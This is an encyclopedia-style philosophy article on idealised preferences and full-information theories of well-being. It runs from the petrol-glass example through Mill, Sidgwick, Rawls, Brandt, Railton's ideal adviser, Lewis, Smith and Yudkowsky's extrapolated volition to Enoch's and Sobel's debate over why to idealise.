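# Idealised preferences and full-information accounts of value

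## What is an idealised preference?

An idealised preference is what a person would want if she knew more or reasoned better. Many philosophers hold that these preferences, rather than the ones people actually have, determine what is good for them. Their theories are called full-information accounts because most of them imagine a person who knows everything relevant to her choice. Thinkers from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, have proposed versions that differ considerably in their details.

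An *idealised preference* is what a person would want after some stated improvement, as opposed to her *actual preference*, which is what she wants now, with the beliefs and abilities she has. Suppose a woman wants to drink from a glass that she believes holds gin but that in fact holds petrol. Her actual preference is to drink. If she knew what the glass held, she would want to leave it alone, and this is her idealised preference, with one extra fact as the improvement. The example is adapted from Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons* (1981), in which a man is about to mix petrol with tonic. Williams used the case to ask what the man has reason to do, but it works just as well for asking what would be good for the woman.

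The word "stated" matters because different improvements can yield different preferences. If she learns only that the glass holds petrol, she may want to go home, but if she also learns that there is a bottle of real gin on the shelf behind her, she may want that. So anyone who appeals to what a person "would want" needs to specify which changes they mean.

Williams allows us to say either that the woman wanted gin or that she wanted what was in the glass. An *intrinsic desire* is a desire for something for its own sake, and an *instrumental desire* is a desire for something as a means to something else. If she simply likes gin, her desire for gin is intrinsic. Her desire for the contents of the glass depends on that desire and on her belief that the contents are gin. Strictly speaking, if the glass held gin, drinking from it would be a case of drinking gin rather than a means to it, and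 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) calls desires of this kind "realizer" desires. The refinement makes little difference here, because correcting her false belief would still remove her desire for the contents of the glass without removing her desire for gin.

### From wanting to full information

The simplest theory that ties a person's good to her wishes is the simple desire theory:

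> X is good for A if and only if A wants X.

Philosophers often say, as Barrett does in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, that the more I want a thing, the better it is for me. On the standard reading, whether I get what I want depends on whether it happens, not on how I feel about it. If I want to win a gold medal and someone tricks me into thinking I have won, I have not got what I wanted.

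The theory has obvious attractions. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, points out that it is hard to believe we benefit someone by giving her things she does not care about and never will. Welfare economists came to equate well-being with the satisfaction of preferences for more practical reasons, because pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, whereas choices can be observed.

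Suppose a woman wants to drink what is in a glass because she thinks it is gin, when it is actually petrol. Drinking it would not be good for her. The quickest way to accommodate this is to count only intrinsic desires, since she wanted gin for its own sake and had no such desire for petrol. The petrol case therefore does not by itself require us to idealise her preferences. Heathwood gives a separate reason to count only intrinsic desires. Someone wants snow in the mountains only so that she can ski there, and then has to cancel her trip. The snow falls anyway, but it does her no good.

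The restriction to intrinsic desires does not screen out every uninformed desire. Heathwood imagines himself longing for a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. He wants the pie for its own sake, but he would probably stop wanting it if he knew what it would do to him. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, adds the case of a woman who is desperate to marry her high school sweetheart and does not know that they would make each other miserable.

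People may also not want things that would be good for them. Sobel imagines that he has never tried pineapple and has no urge to, but would love it if he did. It seems that eating some would still do him good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives a weightier example, a young man who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He could leave the monastery to work as a cook or a gardener, but he stays because he has no idea what those lives would be like. On the simple theory, staying is best for him because it is what he wants, yet it is surely possible that he would have done better outside.

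Cases like these lead to the full-information version:

> X is good for A if and only if A would want X if A were fully informed.

Heathwood takes "fully informed" to mean knowing, and vividly appreciating, all the non-evaluative facts. The appreciation must be vivid because a person can know that a job involves night shifts without having taken in what a year of them is like. The facts must be non-evaluative because the theory would otherwise be circular. If the facts given to the monk included the fact that gardening would be good for him, the theory would rely on the very thing it is meant to explain. Heathwood thinks the simple theory can deal with the pie, since eating it would frustrate so many of the eater's later desires. Whether anyone should idealise at all is still disputed.

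### The wish as what makes a thing good

Both formulas use "if and only if", which means that two things go together but doesn't specify which explains the other.

Two people can accept the full-information formula and still disagree about why friendship is good for someone. One believes that friendship is good for human beings whatever they think of it, and that people who know enough about it can be relied on to want it. For her, an informed wish is a reliable sign that friendship is good but doesn't make it good. The other believes that friendship is good for a person *because* she would want it if she were informed, so without that wish nothing would make it good for her.

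Only the second person is a subjectivist. *Subjectivism* is the view that things are good for a person because of her attitudes, and not independently of them. Sobel likewise holds that a subjectivist must take desires to ground the facts about what is good for someone, not merely track them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on well-being similarly separates the question of which things are good for people from the question of what makes them good. A hedonist, who thinks that pleasure is the only thing good for people in itself, might agree with a desire theorist on every item in a good life. But the hedonist would say that a pleasant afternoon is good for someone because it is pleasant, while the desire theorist would say that it is good because the person wants it.

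Subjectivists say that things are good for us because we want them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry takes an old objection from Aristotle, that people seem to want things because they think those things are good. A woman who longs to write a great novel thinks that a great novel is worth writing, and she would find it odd to hear that its value to her comes from her longing. In the subjectivist's defence, Heathwood asks us to imagine a strange person who has no interest in knowledge or friendship. He thinks that insisting they benefit this person anyway is no more plausible than denying it. I doubt that either example settles the matter, because a reader's verdict will probably depend on whether the novelist or the indifferent person seems the more typical human being.

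Full-information accounts may ground a person's good in a desire that nobody has. Sobel, for example, does not want pineapple, but would want it if he were fully informed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry takes the strict view that giving a person something she does not now desire satisfies no desire, so a theory that still counts it as a benefit is no longer a desire theory. On this view, information can rule out some of a person's desires but cannot add to her good anything she does not yet want. Sobel is more permissive, and describes full-information accounts as letting the preferences of the improved person determine what is good for the actual one. Most of the well-known accounts take the permissive view, which they need in order to be helpful in the monk's case.

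### Well-being, reasons and rightness

Philosophers have used idealised preferences to define at least three things, which are easy to run together.

Idealised preferences are used to explain, among other things, a person's well-being, or how well her life goes for her, and her reasons for action. Williams held, roughly, that a person has a reason to do something only if she could come to be moved to do it by deliberating soundly from the motives she already has. His main example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story, whose family presses him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If sound deliberation from his own motives would never lead him to enlist, then on Williams's account he has no reason to, whatever his family says. On this account, a person may also have a reason she is unaware of, because she does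 not know some fact closely related to her situation.

The last use of idealised preferences is in accounts of moral rightness. One family of theories holds that an act is right if and only if an ideal observer, someone well informed and suitably impartial, would approve of it. Idealised preferences can also play an indirect role. Loeb (1995) notes that the philosopher Peter Railton first defines a person's good by what she would want for herself if fully informed, then builds his account of moral rightness on that definition.

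What is good for a person can differ from what she has reason to do and from what is morally admirable. Giving blood, for example, takes an hour and leaves the donor with a sore arm, so it may be slightly bad for her. She may still have good reason to do it, since she cares about strangers, and it may be morally admirable. Because of cases like this, defenders of full-information accounts of well-being usually count only some of a person's informed wishes towards her own good. If they counted all of them, whatever a fully informed person wanted would be good for her by definition, so she could never sacrifice her own good for someone else's.

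The main case is well-being, where philosophers have worked out the idea in most detail. Sobel confines his argument to well-being but expects it to carry over to reasons for action without much trouble.

### Credence and utility

So far the woman has simply believed that the glass holds gin. But beliefs and wishes come in degrees, which decision theory represents with numbers. A *credence* is how probable a person takes something to be, from 0 to 1. A *utility* is how strongly she favours an outcome.

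Suppose that her utility for drinking gin is 10, her utility for drinking petrol is −1,000, and her utility for leaving the glass alone is 0. Suppose also that her credence that the glass holds gin is 0.999, which leaves 0.001 for petrol. To find the expected utility of drinking, multiply the utility of each outcome by her credence in it and add the results:

> (0.999 × 10) + (0.001 × −1,000) = 9.99 − 1 = 8.99

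That is more than 0, so she drinks. Now let her catch a faint whiff of petrol, so that her credence in gin falls to 0.95:

> (0.95 × 10) + (0.05 × −1,000) = 9.5 − 50 = −40.5

Now she leaves the glass alone. With these utilities, she drinks only if her credence that it is gin is above about 0.99. If someone proves to her that it is petrol, that credence drops to 0 and the expected utility of drinking drops to −1,000. Her beliefs have changed, but her utilities have not, since she likes gin and dreads petrol as much as before.

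This suggests a recipe for an idealised preference: keep the person's utilities, replace her credences with the truth, and work out what she would choose. The recipe works for the glass, but it may not work as well elsewhere, because learning can change utilities too. Williams observes that a person may lose her desire for a prospect when she forms a more concrete idea of what it would involve, and that imagination can also create desires.

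The recipe also assumes that people have settled utilities to keep. Decision theorists usually derive utilities from a person's preferences between pairs of options, which requires those preferences to be consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire describes a 1971 experiment by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic that casts some doubt on this consistency. They offered people two bets, each worth about $4 on average, but with different top prizes and maximum losses. People tended to favour one bet when choosing between the two, but often bid more for the right to play the other. This suggests that some of the finer comparisons depend on how the experimenter asks. Because the bets were close to equal in value, the result doesn't cast doubt on strong preferences, such as not wanting to drink petrol.

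### What the idea requires

If what a person would want determines what is good for her, we must be able to separate her wishes from her beliefs and to say what it would mean to improve her knowledge and her cognitive capacity (her ability to reason, remember and imagine). What she would want must also be definite enough for someone to act on.

The petrol example makes it look easy to separate a mistaken wish from a sound one, because the person also wants gin, and that wish doesn't depend on the mistake. Not every mistaken wish has a sound one underneath it. If Aristotle is right that people want things because they think them good, then a wish may depend partly on a belief. Suppose a man wants to be a priest because he believes that God has called him. If the belief is false, it is far from clear what he would want without it. There is also a practical difficulty, since an onlooker who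 sees only that a woman drinks from a doubtful glass cannot tell whether she is nearly certain that it holds gin or dreads petrol less than most people do.

The woman with the glass needs one short sentence to improve her preference. The monk needs to know what it would be like to spend decades as a gardener, and he probably couldn't learn that from any number of sentences. He might need to try it, or he might need a better imagination, which would be a change in him as well as in what he knows. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wellbeing, welfare, utility and quality of life* makes the case for informed desires over actual ones and then immediately asks in what sense they must be "informed".

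Williams is least strict about definiteness. He thinks there is an "essential indeterminacy" in what counts as rational deliberation, with no sharp line between thinking a matter through and undergoing a conversion, and he sees this as a merit in a theory of reasons. He may be right about that, since a person can have reasons for several incompatible things at once. But the indeterminacy is more of a problem for anyone who has to decide on another person's behalf. If one sound way of informing the monk would leave him wanting the garden and another equally sound way would leave him wanting the kitchen, an abbot who must find him a place still does not know where to send him.

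## How do the main accounts describe the idealised person?

Each account has an *idealisation procedure*, the set of changes that turns the actual person into the improved one. The young monk who cannot picture life as a cook or a gardener needs more than one missing fact, and philosophers disagree about what to give him. Some procedures add only facts. Others add experience or imagination, and several also remove things such as panic or faulty reasoning. The theorist must also decide whether to ask the improved monk what he wants for himself or what he wants for the actual monk, because the answers can be very different.

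### Experience and foresight

John Stuart Mill relied on real people rather than an imagined one. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he proposed judging which of two pleasures is more valuable by consulting people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them prefer one, regardless of any feeling that they ought to, that pleasure is the more desirable. Mill expected critics to object that many people who have known the higher pleasures later drift into indolence. He replied that such people have usually lost the capacity for the higher pleasures before they give them up, so a competent judge must still be able to enjoy both. If the competent judges disagree, the majority decides.

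For the monk, this means asking people who have lived both inside and outside a monastery. Such people exist, which is a considerable advantage, but a life that suited most of them might not suit him. Since Mill was a hedonist, the natural reading is that the judges' preference is evidence that one pleasure is better and doesn't make it better.

In the seventh edition of *The Methods of Ethics* (1907), Henry Sidgwick considers defining a man's future good on the whole as what he himself would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him and adequately realised them in imagination. A monk considering life as a gardener, for example, would foresee having to work outdoors in January, and imagining that work would let it affect what he wants. The definition relies on his present desires, as they respond to the futures he imagines. If ten years of gardening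 would give him new desires, those count only as one more consequence for him to foresee.

Sidgwick, whom later writers usually credit with the full-information account, had reservations about this definition. He noticed that it depends only on which of a man's impulses would prevail under certain conditions, and includes no judgment that he ought to want anything. He thought it closer to common sense to say that a man's good is what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason.

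### Careful reasoning and therapy

John Rawls applied Sidgwick's idea to whole plans of life in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He first discards plans that fail some elementary principles, for instance because another plan would achieve all the same aims and more. A person's good is then fixed by the plan he would choose from the rest with what Rawls calls *deliberative rationality*. The person uses all the relevant facts to consider what carrying out each plan would be like, and finds the one that would best fulfil his more fundamental desires. He makes no errors of calculation and has no misconceptions about what he really wants. The last condition goes beyond Sidgwick's definition, since someone could know every fact about the priesthood and still misjudge how much he wants to be a priest.

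Rawls places no limit on what the plan may contain. He imagines an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and accepts that counting grass is this man's good.

The economist John Harsanyi needed preferences that a utilitarian could add up across a whole society. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he distinguishes a person's manifest preferences, which show in his behaviour, from his *true preferences*, which he would have if he had all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. The last condition rules out rage and panic but not malice, because a sadist can be both calm and well informed. Harsanyi separately excludes antisocial preferences, such as those arising from sadism or envy, from the social total.

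Richard Brandt says more than these three writers about how facts change desires. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he counts a desire as rational if it would survive, or result from, what he calls *cognitive psychotherapy*. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at times when they bear on what she wants. She makes no mistakes in logic. Nobody praises or rewards her for reaching a particular result, because Brandt wants any change to come from the facts alone. The facts are those that current science and public evidence support, so she is well informed but not omniscient.

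Suppose a dog bit a woman when she was four, and she has avoided all dogs ever since. Brandt would suspect that she has generalised from an untypical example. To test this, she repeatedly pictures the hundreds of dogs that have walked past her without incident. Brandt counts her aversion as irrational if it fades, and as rational if it persists however often she repeats the exercise. This is odd, since the aversion may have survived only because she acquired it so young. Brandt has to accept such results because his test doesn't rely on judgements about which desires are worth having.

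Robert Shope raises a different objection in *Rawls, Brandt, and the Definition of Rational Desires* (1978). People sometimes form a belief out of prejudice and later come across good evidence for it, and Shope argues that Brandt overlooks the parallel possibility for desires. A man might want something for bad reasons even though the facts, if he attended to them, would give him good reasons to want it. His desire would pass the therapy, but it is still irrational today because the facts have too little influence on it. Shope blames the conditional "would" in Brandt's definition, and he has the same complaint about Rawls.

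### The conditional fallacy

Shope named this kind of mistake the *conditional fallacy* in another paper from the same year, *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy* (Shope 1978). Roughly, someone commits the fallacy when they explain what makes a statement true by saying what would happen under some condition, but overlook that the condition itself could change whether the statement is true. One of the paper's cases concerns a woman who is wide awake, is not in pain and does not believe she is. Roderick Firth's definition of warranted belief implies that she is warranted in thinking she is in pain, because of what would happen to her if she met the condition in the definition.

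Suikkanen illustrates the mistake in *Contractualism and the conditional fallacy* with Mark Johnston's example of a shy chameleon, which sits green on its leaf but blushes red whenever anyone looks at it. If we define a red thing as one that would look red to normal observers in good light, the chameleon counts as red the whole time, even when it is green.

Giving a person full information can change the desires an account is trying to identify. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, remarks that a fully informed person presumably wants no more information, since there is none left to get. For example, a monk would probably benefit a great deal from reading a book about what gardeners do all day, but he would have no wish to read it if he were fully informed. So if what is good for a person is literally what they would want with full information, learning is never good for anyone. This is awkward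 for a theory whose appeal depends on people being better off when they know more.

The formula can also count something harmful as good. Suikkanen describes a squash player with a violent temper, an example that Gary Watson introduced and Michael Smith later used. If the player loses and goes to shake hands with his opponent, he will lose control and hit her. A fully rational version of him would be calm and would want to shake hands. If the player's good is whatever his improved self would want to do, we have to conclude that he should go to shake hands.

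In both examples, the theorist treats the improved person as someone to copy. Smith proposes that the actual person should instead ask the improved one for advice. Overton (1996), reviewing Smith's paper on the subject, points out that a calm self may manage things that a tense one cannot, so it would be foolish to copy the calm self and better to ask him what to do, given one's hang-ups. The rational squash player knows that the actual player will throw a punch if he stays, and so would want him to go straight to the changing room.

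### Railton's adviser

Peter Railton had built the same change into his definition of a person's good some years earlier. He starts with an actual person, A. He gives A unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination, along with complete knowledge of his own body and mind, his history, his circumstances and the laws of nature. He also removes any failure to take the means to his ends. The result is A+. We can then compare two formulas:

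A+ is the idealised version of a person, A. On the copying account, X is good for A if and only if A+ would want X for himself. On the advice account, X is good for A if and only if A+ would want A to want or seek X, were A+ to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances.

Railton adopts the second formula. Philosophers call an A+ in this role an *ideal adviser*, a person's improved self, whose wishes for the actual person determine what is good for that person. This formula gives the right answer about the book. The improved monk has no use for it, but he can see that he would do well to want it if he were back in the actual monk's position, knowing so little about life outside.

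Railton's own example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country. He is homesick, his stomach is upset, and he craves a familiar drink, a tall glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus, his idealised self, can see that Lonnie is dehydrated, which is common among tourists and hard to notice in oneself. Milk is hard to digest, so it would upset his stomach further and worsen the dehydration. Plenty of clear fluids would soon make him feel better and even help with the homesickness, though Lonnie-Plus also knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find them to drink. Taking everything into account, Lonnie-Plus might well want himself to want clear fluids rather than milk if he were in Lonnie's place. Clear fluids are therefore good for Lonnie, although he doesn't want any.

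Lonnie's case is easy, like that of the woman with the glass of petrol, because he already wants to feel better and one medical fact is enough to show him how. The example illustrates how the account works but doesn't show that we need all of it, since a doctor with no special access to Lonnie's improved self would give him the same advice. The idealised adviser matters more in a case like the monk's, where learning the facts may change what the monk wants for its own sake.

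Railton adds a second traveller, Tad, who is in the same state as Lonnie but happens to want clear fluids and drinks them. Tad perks up and Lonnie stays listless. Railton thinks we can explain the difference by saying that Tad's wants were closer to his interests, even if Tad was just lucky. The explanation would fail if it appealed instead to what each man *believes* his interests to be, since Lonnie could be convinced that milk was good for him and feel no better for drinking it. Railton wants to show that facts about a person's good can explain things as other facts do, including why some people end up more satisfied than others.

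Railton holds that clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of the facts Lonnie-Plus would consult, such as the state of Lonnie's body, his tastes and the effects of various drinks, and not because Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want them. He compares the adviser to someone who knows all the physics of a lump of uranium and so has a credence of one fifth that it will decay at a certain rate. The physical facts make the chance one fifth, and her credence follows them. Railton's view is therefore closer than it first appears to the view that an informed wish is a reliable sign of what is good. It stays near subjectivism because the underlying facts include what Lonnie likes and could come to like. Someone built differently would have a different good, and Railton accepts, as Rawls does with the man who counts grass, that some people's good may include things the rest of us find unappetising.

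### What the adviser goes by

Asking what A+ would advise, rather than copying what he wants for himself, removes the chameleon problem only if A+ can keep his own situation out of his advice. Railton admits that this may be psychologically impossible. He says that giving someone full knowledge may disturb the wishes we were trying to measure, much as asking people about their preferences tends to alter the preferences they report. He thinks this calls for caution rather than scepticism, because such interference also affects the study of ordinary wants.

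Even if the adviser can set his own situation aside, he needs a standard to guide him, and Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, asks what that standard is supposed to be. A man may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but this desire reflects the man's own goals and doesn't show what is good for the neighbour. Similarly, an adviser might want a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for the actual person. We would conclude that he perversely wanted that person to suffer, not that hard work must be good for them.

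One reply is that the adviser should want for the actual person what he wants for himself, except the things that person would not enjoy. An adviser with a trained palate wants expensive wine for himself, but he would not recommend it to someone who can't tell it from cheap wine. Shemmer objects that this adjustment relies on the ideas of pleasure and well-being that the account is meant to explain. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent instead would also make the definition of well-being circular, because to be benevolent towards someone is to aim at her well-being.

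Railton's wording gives a partial answer. His adviser considers what he would want if he were to take A's place, so he has the sort of concern for A that people usually have for their own futures. This solves the problem of the indifferent neighbour, but not the problem of wishes like the blood donor's, which are for the sake of other people. To exclude such wishes, we would have to tell the adviser to consider only what he wants for A's own sake, and that phrase is hard to explain without using the idea of A's good.

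Information may also change the adviser in ways it does not require. Shemmer imagines an adviser who has undergone a religious conversion that his information merely permits. He now wants his actual self to convert too, but the actual self, on hearing this, sees no reason to. Shemmer suggests that an adviser may give only advice he could in principle justify to the actual person or, failing that, to somebody she reasonably trusts. She might still wonder whether such an adviser could exist, or why his wishes should count as hers.

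The move to advice also works only for attitudes that one person can have on another's behalf. Suikkanen discusses Nicholas Southwood's theory that an act is wrong if we would all agree to live by a code forbidding it, were we perfectly rational in how we deliberate together. Suikkanen argues that perfectly rational deliberators would never settle disputes by force, so they would have no use for a rule against it. Treating them as advisers does not solve the problem, because they can want us to adopt the rule but cannot agree to it on our behalf. One person can want something on another's behalf, so the move to advice looks more promising for accounts of a person's good.

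### Wanting to want

Railton asks what A+, the idealised adviser, would want A to *want*, partly to keep the adviser's own needs out of the answer. David Lewis uses desires about desires for another purpose, to distinguish valuing a thing from merely craving it. He holds that to value something is to desire to desire it. A thoughtful addict may desire his drug intensely but wish that he didn't, and so, on Lewis's account, he does not value it.

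In a 1989 symposium paper, republished online as *Dispositional theories of value* (2009), Lewis argued that values are whatever we would tend to value under ideal conditions. His ideal conditions are much more modest than Railton's. We need the fullest possible *imaginative acquaintance* with the thing in question, which means imagining vividly and thoroughly what it would be like for it to be real. To assess the gardener's life, the monk must be able to imagine it well, but he needn't know the chemistry of soil unless that would help him imagine it better. Because Lewis writes of what "we" would value, his theory is about values in general, and it becomes an account of one person's good only if we replace "we" with "he".

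Michael Smith's contribution to the same symposium, in Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989), *Dispositional Theories of Value*, has a narrower topic, moral rightness, and he notes that his theory and Lewis's do not compete. He wants to explain how a moral judgment can be a belief and yet be necessarily connected to motivation. If judging an act desirable means believing that one would want it under suitable conditions, then the judgment is a belief about one's own desires, and someone who makes it but lacks the desire is falling short by her own standards. Smith (2009) later describes the suitable conditions as being "fully rational", which means being in a state that escapes every criticism from the point of view of reason.

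This description would be empty if "fully rational" just meant wanting whatever one has reason to want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) notes that such a definition puts no limits on what can be a reason. Smith gives a fuller definition, on which a fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, deliberates correctly, and tries to make her desires coherent. Suppose a woman wants to help her sister move house, to visit a sick colleague and to teach the boy next door to read. Acquiring a general desire to help the people around her would tie these desires together and justify them. Smith thinks the enlarged set would be more unified, and therefore rationally preferable. If she also wanted an old schoolfriend's business to fail, that desire might fit so badly with the others that she would lose it.

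Brandt's therapy leaves a desire alone unless facts and logic dislodge it, whereas Smith's procedure can add or remove a desire to improve the whole set. Overton sees no obligation to follow Smith's procedure, since a person might reasonably leave some arbitrary desires as they are instead of justifying all of them systematically. This objection has particular force because Smith also expects all fully rational people to end up with the same desires. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) says that his 1994 book *The Moral Problem* was wrong about how reason can criticise intrinsic desires, and he looks for a better answer in the nature of agency.

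### Extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to say what a very powerful artificial intelligence should try to do, assuming its designers could make it do what they intended. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but in a sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his *volition*.

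A person's *extrapolated volition* is what she would want if she knew more, thought faster and were more the person she wishes to be. The case of Fred and his boxes is an example of knowing more. Thinking faster also includes thinking better. In Yudkowsky's example, a person plans to reach a banana with an elaborate arrangement of ropes and sticks, but would find and prefer a simpler method if he had another week to think.

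Yudkowsky's clause about being more as one wishes to be has no close counterpart in the accounts by Sidgwick or Railton. Yudkowsky imagines a man, Fred, who has decided to kill Steve and claims that his reason is that Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, and the stated reason is a rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at what he had planned. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve. Learning more facts about Steve might not have changed Fred's mind, since a man can hate someone he knows everything about. The standard for improving Fred comes from his own hopes, which makes Yudkowsky's account similar to Lewis's, which also appeals to the desires that people would like to have.

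Railton goes straight to the fully informed person, while Yudkowsky measures how far the extrapolation has gone and trusts it less the further it goes. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the actual person. It ranges from results he would readily agree with once he heard the explanation to results he would find incomprehensible. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is, and *muddle* is how far the person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would complain if he got a banana and also if he didn't. Yudkowsky thinks that people who act on someone else's behalf should keep to short distances, and should defer to him if he has heard the argument and still disagrees.

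Yudkowsky's diamond case involves copying the idealised person's choice, since he asks which box an informed Fred would choose. This does no harm, because learning where the diamond is doesn't stop Fred wanting it. For very distant selves, he describes something closer to advice. He supposes that our remote future selves have an 80% probability of attaching huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake now but probably a good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes we have, so warnings from distant selves should carry more weight than their recommendations.

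These accounts idealise one person at a time. Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI adds a step that combines the extrapolated volitions of everyone alive into a *coherent extrapolated volition*. He would have the AI model how people would develop in one another's company, because people don't grow up in isolation. It would then look for wishes on which many people strongly agree and which few strongly oppose. A weak and muddled preference among 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one among 10%. The AI would need wide agreement to steer humanity towards one specific future, but less to rule out one specific disaster. If the wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, it should call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

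Harsanyi also idealises people before combining their preferences, but he adds the preferences up and excludes malicious ones by rule. Yudkowsky has no such rule and relies on people's wish to be better, and on opposition from others, to keep malicious preferences from prevailing. The result therefore depends on how many people wish to be better and how strongly.

The table sets out what each account gives the improved person and what it is that the theorist then asks.

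| Account | Facts | Capacities | Conditions of reflection | Question asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill | First-hand experience of both pleasures | Still able to enjoy both | Leaves aside moral obligation; the majority decides | Which pleasure do you prefer? |
| Sidgwick | All consequences of every open course | Enough imagination to take them in | Judges from present desires | What do you now desire on the whole? |
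| Rawls | All relevant facts | No errors of calculation | Reviews what each plan would be like; no mistake about own desires | Which plan of life do you choose? |
| Harsanyi | All relevant facts | The most careful reasoning possible | State of mind that best favours rational choice | What do you prefer? |
| Brandt | Facts that current science and public evidence support | Sound logic, vivid awareness | Repeated exposure to the facts, without pressure | Does the desire survive, or arise? |
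| Railton | Everything about the person, his circumstances and the laws of nature | Unlimited reasoning and imagination | No failure to take the means to his ends | What would you want to want in A's place? |
| Lewis | Whatever helps in imagining the thing | Fullest possible imaginative acquaintance | Attends to the thing in question | Do we desire to desire it? |
| Smith | All relevant truths, no false beliefs | Correct deliberation | Makes desires coherent and unified | What do you want your actual self to do? |
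| Yudkowsky | More than the person now knows | Faster and better thinking | More as the person wishes to be, having grown up further with others | What do you wish, and where do many people's wishes agree? |

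## Why should what I would want count for more than what I do want?

Subjectivists hold that a person's attitudes make things good for her. Yet Brandt, Railton and many others appeal to the attitudes she would have after some improvement, rather than the ones she actually has. Enoch (2005) argues in *Why idealize?* that subjectivists have no good reason to do this unless they are willing to revise our ordinary concept of value.

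Enoch objects to all theories on which what is good, right or reasonable depends on how people would respond in ideal conditions. In a detailed reply, Sobel discusses only well-being, because an objection to all such theories is mistaken if it fails against one of them.

### Improving a watch

Suppose you look at your watch to find out the time. You can make this method more reliable by charging the battery or cleaning the mechanism. These improvements make sense because the time doesn't depend on what your watch shows.

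Now imagine that the reading on your watch determined what time it was. If the watch stopped at noon, it would be noon. A fresh battery could not bring the reading any closer to the correct time, because whatever the watch showed would be correct. Enoch thinks that subjectivists are in this position with wishes. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The natural reason to improve a procedure is that it helps us find out something that doesn't depend on the procedure.
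2. According to subjectivists, a person's good does depend on her wishes.
3. So subjectivists cannot give the natural reason for improving her wishes.
4. They do have a reason to consult her actual wishes, because they became subjectivists in order to connect a person's good to the person as she is.
5. So unless they can find some other reason to idealise, they are only patching their theory to avoid embarrassing results.

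A philosopher could avoid this problem by treating informed wishes as only a reliable sign of what is good for someone, just as a charged watch is a reliable sign of the time, but that would mean giving up subjectivism. Enoch concludes that subjectivists face a dilemma. Relying on actual wishes preserves the reason for their theory but gives very implausible verdicts about cases such as the glass of petrol, while idealising improves the verdicts but removes that reason.

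### Other reasons to idealise

Enoch argues that idealising needs a justification beyond better verdicts. He grants, for the sake of argument, that idealising theories get every case right, but points out that a great many different theories could do so. For instance, a list of everything that is good for each person would match all the cases without explaining any of them.

David Lewis appealed instead to what we do when we are unsure whether something is good. Someone wondering whether to become a nurse talks to nurses, tries to picture the work, and then trusts her resulting wish more than the one she started with. Perhaps the idealised wish is just the end point of this practice. Enoch replies that people do this because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that there are independent facts about value and that a well-informed imagination helps to detect them. On his reading, people treat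 their wishes as evidence of what is valuable, much as they treat a watch as evidence of the time.

An idealiser can accept this reading and say that ordinary people are wrong. She then proposes a revised concept of value that drops the independent facts but keeps most of the old concept's uses. Enoch concedes that his arguments do not count against this move. He concludes that, among theories of this type, only "the revisionary kind" can probably justify idealising. Sobel observes that this is a large concession, because Brandt, Railton, Lewis and Williams all offered their accounts in roughly this spirit.

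Jurjako (2017), in *Normative reasons*, defends the revisionary route with an analogy to colour. Many philosophers think that being red is a matter of looking red to people, but they specify people with normal eyesight in daylight, so a tomato's appearance under a yellow street lamp doesn't decide its colour. A property can therefore depend on our responses even though some of those responses don't count. This is a reply to anyone who thinks that idealising is inconsistent with subjectivism. However, the analogy doesn't establish which conditions to choose for wishes, or what would make them the counterpart of daylight.

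### Tasting ice cream

Sobel thinks Enoch has overlooked the best reason for idealising. Suppose you want to find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. You might have her clear her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. You could also run the test double-blind, so that nobody knows which flavour is which. You can choose these precautions to improve the test without knowing which flavour will win, and without believing that one flavour is best for her whatever she thinks of it.

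So the improved procedure can be right or wrong about what each flavour is like to eat. This is a fact about the ice cream and the taster, and it doesn't include a verdict on which flavour is good for her. Sobel thinks information plays the same role in a full-information account. A person learns from it what an option would really be like, and then likes the option or doesn't.

Sobel also makes an argument about what it is to want something. A woman who is desperate to marry her unsuitable high school sweetheart pictures a happy marriage. Sobel accepts that she wants to marry him in the ordinary sense, but her desire responds to the marriage as she falsely imagines it, so in another sense she doesn't want the actual marriage. People mean something like this when they say, after a disappointment, that they didn't really want what they got. Sobel argues that if a person's good depends on whether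 she wants a thing, it is natural for a subjectivist to look to desires that respond to the thing as it is.

Sobel also doubts that idealisers were trying to rig the results. Critics often complain that nobody could know much about what a fully informed person would want, and someone who had already decided on the answers would surely have chosen a more predictable procedure.

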